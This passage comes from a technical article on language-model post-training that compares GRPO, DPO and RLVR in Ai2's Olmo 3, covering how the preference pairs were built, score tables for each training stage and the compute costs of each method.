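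The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, giving advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) leaves this step out because it gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. The division triples the advantage of a right answer when it is the only one in a group of eight, from 0.875 to 2.65, but only doubles it when four of the eight are right, from 0.5 to 1.

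When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and sample others to keep the batch full.

GRPO also reduced the number of networks that reinforcement learning needs. PPO usually uses four. GRPO removes the value function, and for mathematics and code a checking program replaces the reward model. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty after finding that training stayed stable without it, so they no longer needed a reference model. This left only the policy and the copies of it that write the answers, whereas DPO uses two networks, the policy and a reference model.

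### Olmo 3's pairs

Olmo 3 has 7 or 32 billion parameters and comes in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

The Think models first went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Much of the reasoning in these examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The UltraFeedback method was a poor fit for creating the preference pairs because it needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues instead used the delta learning approach of Geng and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer to each of 200,000 prompts and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no grading of either answer.

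An experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model shows why the team used rejected answers. The SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten tests. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered this to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. DPO, with the same answers preferred over those of Qwen3 0.6B, instead raised the SFT model's average to 72.9. Zephyr's team had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the SFT data already contained better reasoning than Qwen3 32B's answers, so the model could not improve by imitating them.

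The Instruct models used about 260,000 prompts. Most of the method was the same, with the Qwen models' reasoning mode switched off. The team also wanted pairs judged by a GPT model, so it updated the Tülu 3 pipeline with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the answers. The new data gave no improvement over the old and could even give worse results. Almost all the answers were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones differed too little in quality. The team fixed this by having weak models answer every prompt and always rejecting the worst answer.

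Large models also tend to write longer answers than small ones, so the pairs would have taught the model to be wordy. For ordinary conversation, the team kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

Some effects of the data were hard to predict. Adding more prompts about code lowered the scores on code, and beyond a certain point, adding more preference pairs of any kind made the model worse. The researchers therefore tuned the size of the dataset, as they would the learning rate.

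### What each stage added to Olmo 3

After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 continued the model's reinforcement learning for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The last score for the Think model comes from this longer run.

| Test | Think 32B: SFT → DPO → RLVR → longer RLVR | Instruct 32B: SFT → DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
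| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 → 80.1 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
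| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 → 83.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming in both models, and it also helped noticeably with mathematics and logic puzzles. This is a change from 2023, probably because of the data. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 32B scores 71.0 and the 0.6B model 15.2, so the two answers in a pair often differed in the quality of their reasoning. The answers in UltraFeedback's pairs had differed mostly in how well they handled ordinary requests.

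Reinforcement learning helped more than DPO with following exact instructions, where DPO made the Think model slightly worse, and with competition mathematics. The 34.6 points it added to the Instruct model's score on AIME 2025 are partly misleading, because it may have restored an ability the model already had. Ai2 built the Instruct model from the Think SFT model, which scores 66.2, and then trained it to answer directly, which lowered the score to 8.2.

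On chat, by contrast, DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 9.5 points for the Think model and 27.5 for the Instruct model, and reinforcement learning then reversed some or all of the gain. The longer run returned the Think model's score to exactly its level after SFT. Scores fell even though the prompts for reinforcement learning included general conversation, with Qwen3 32B scoring the answers. In a separate test, training on exact instructions alone lowered the AlpacaEval score more, so the mixture of prompts did limit the loss.

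The table can't show whether DPO was necessary, because reinforcement learning might have reached the same scores without it. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model with 1,000 updates of RLVR.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
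| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone, and using both was best. These are single runs, and about a third of the 2.2-point gap between the last two rows comes from GPQA, a science test on which scores vary a lot from run to run. Still, Ettinger and colleagues report that the model without DPO never overtook the model with DPO on any test they tracked during training. Lambert and colleagues had also usually found better test scores in their earlier Tülu 3 experiments when RLVR started from a stronger model.

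The best explanation for why DPO helps here is that it makes the model more likely to solve a hard problem occasionally. Given up to 32 tries at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more of them at least once than the SFT model did. GRPO can learn from a problem only if some answers in the group are right, because when all eight are wrong, they all get a reward of zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

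### How far the reasoning recipes spread

DPO let small teams train respectable chat models in 2023. Published reinforcement learning recipes have similarly let teams with much larger budgets train reasoning models.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3 32B, Alibaba's open model of the same size, scored 70.9. Olmo scored lower than Qwen3 on programming (83.3 to 90.2) and logic puzzles (80.1 to 88.3). Ai2 has released the prompts, checking programs, training code and logs, so another team can follow every step.

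Ai2 also published the engineering that shortened such runs. Its models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, with a limit of about 32,000. In a simple set-up, chips that finish a short answer sit idle until the longest one in the batch is done, which would have wasted up to 54% of the computing. Ai2's code starts a new answer as soon as one ends. It also loads the newest version of the policy into the generating chips without stopping them, even mid-answer. With these and other changes, speed in a benchmark rose from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second, and the time for a training run of the 7B model fell from about 15 days to six.

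Even so, reinforcement learning costs far more than DPO. The longer run behind Olmo 3.1 used 224 H100 chips for 21 days, or about 113,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $226,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. One DPO run on the same model took at most 18 hours on 64 chips, which would cost about $2,300. Most of the difference comes from generating the answers used in training. In the 32B run, 20 machines generated answers for eight that trained on them, and the eight still spent 75% of their time waiting.

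This comparison understates the compute DPO used, because it leaves out generating the data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports about 4.9 million chip-hours spent on synthetic data for all three stages. Training the 32B Think model, including pretraining, took about 1.4 million. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the chips were of different makes, but generating data was clearly a large part of the effort. Ai2 has released the preference pairs, so later teams can use them for free.

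Reinforcement learning also contributed less to the Think model than its name might suggest. The model scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, when it had only imitated reasoning written by other models, and DPO and RLVR together added 11.9 points. OLMo 2, the previous generation, had scored 0.9. So for a small team, the closest thing to Zephyr's recipe is probably SFT on published reasoning from a stronger model. That model now comes from a Chinese developer that gives its models away, rather than from OpenAI, so the team doesn't have to buy access but still depends on someone else's reinforcement learning.

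### DPO in other models, and Lambert's verdict

DPO has remained in use, usually in the middle of a pipeline. In his course, Lambert lists several recent open models besides Olmo 3:

| Model | Developer | Role of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | Hugging Face | on reasoning text, after SFT |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Liquid AI | length-normalised, on partly fresh answers, before a final stage of RLVR |
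| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Nvidia | combined in one offline stage with a loss that learns from single answers labelled good or bad |

SmolLM3 is the closest to Zephyr, since Hugging Face trained it with SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. Liquid AI's use of some freshly generated answers fits Meta's finding that semi-online DPO could perform about as well as GRPO. Nvidia scored its data with a reward model that writes out its judgments, so DPO no longer removed the need for one.

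Lambert wrote in 2026 that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works particularly well in recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teachers and leave the model uneven, but may help less in cleaner recipes. He also thinks most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models. In an earlier version of his book, he predicted that reasoning models would renew investment in reinforcement learning for preferences as well. DeepSeek-R1's final stage fits that prediction.

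Lambert worked on Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he has no obvious reason to understate DPO's value. But he presents his account of the leading laboratories as hypotheses, and the laboratories' reports are too vague to check it against.

Olmo 3's results support his claim about the ceiling. More preference pairs eventually made the models worse, whereas the Think model was still improving after 2,300 updates of reinforcement learning, when Ai2 ran out of computing time. But the results also count against a strong reading of his verdict, because the best 7B model in the four-way comparison had gone through DPO first. That comparison stopped at 1,000 updates, so it doesn't show whether DPO's advantage would last through a run as long as Olmo 3.1's.
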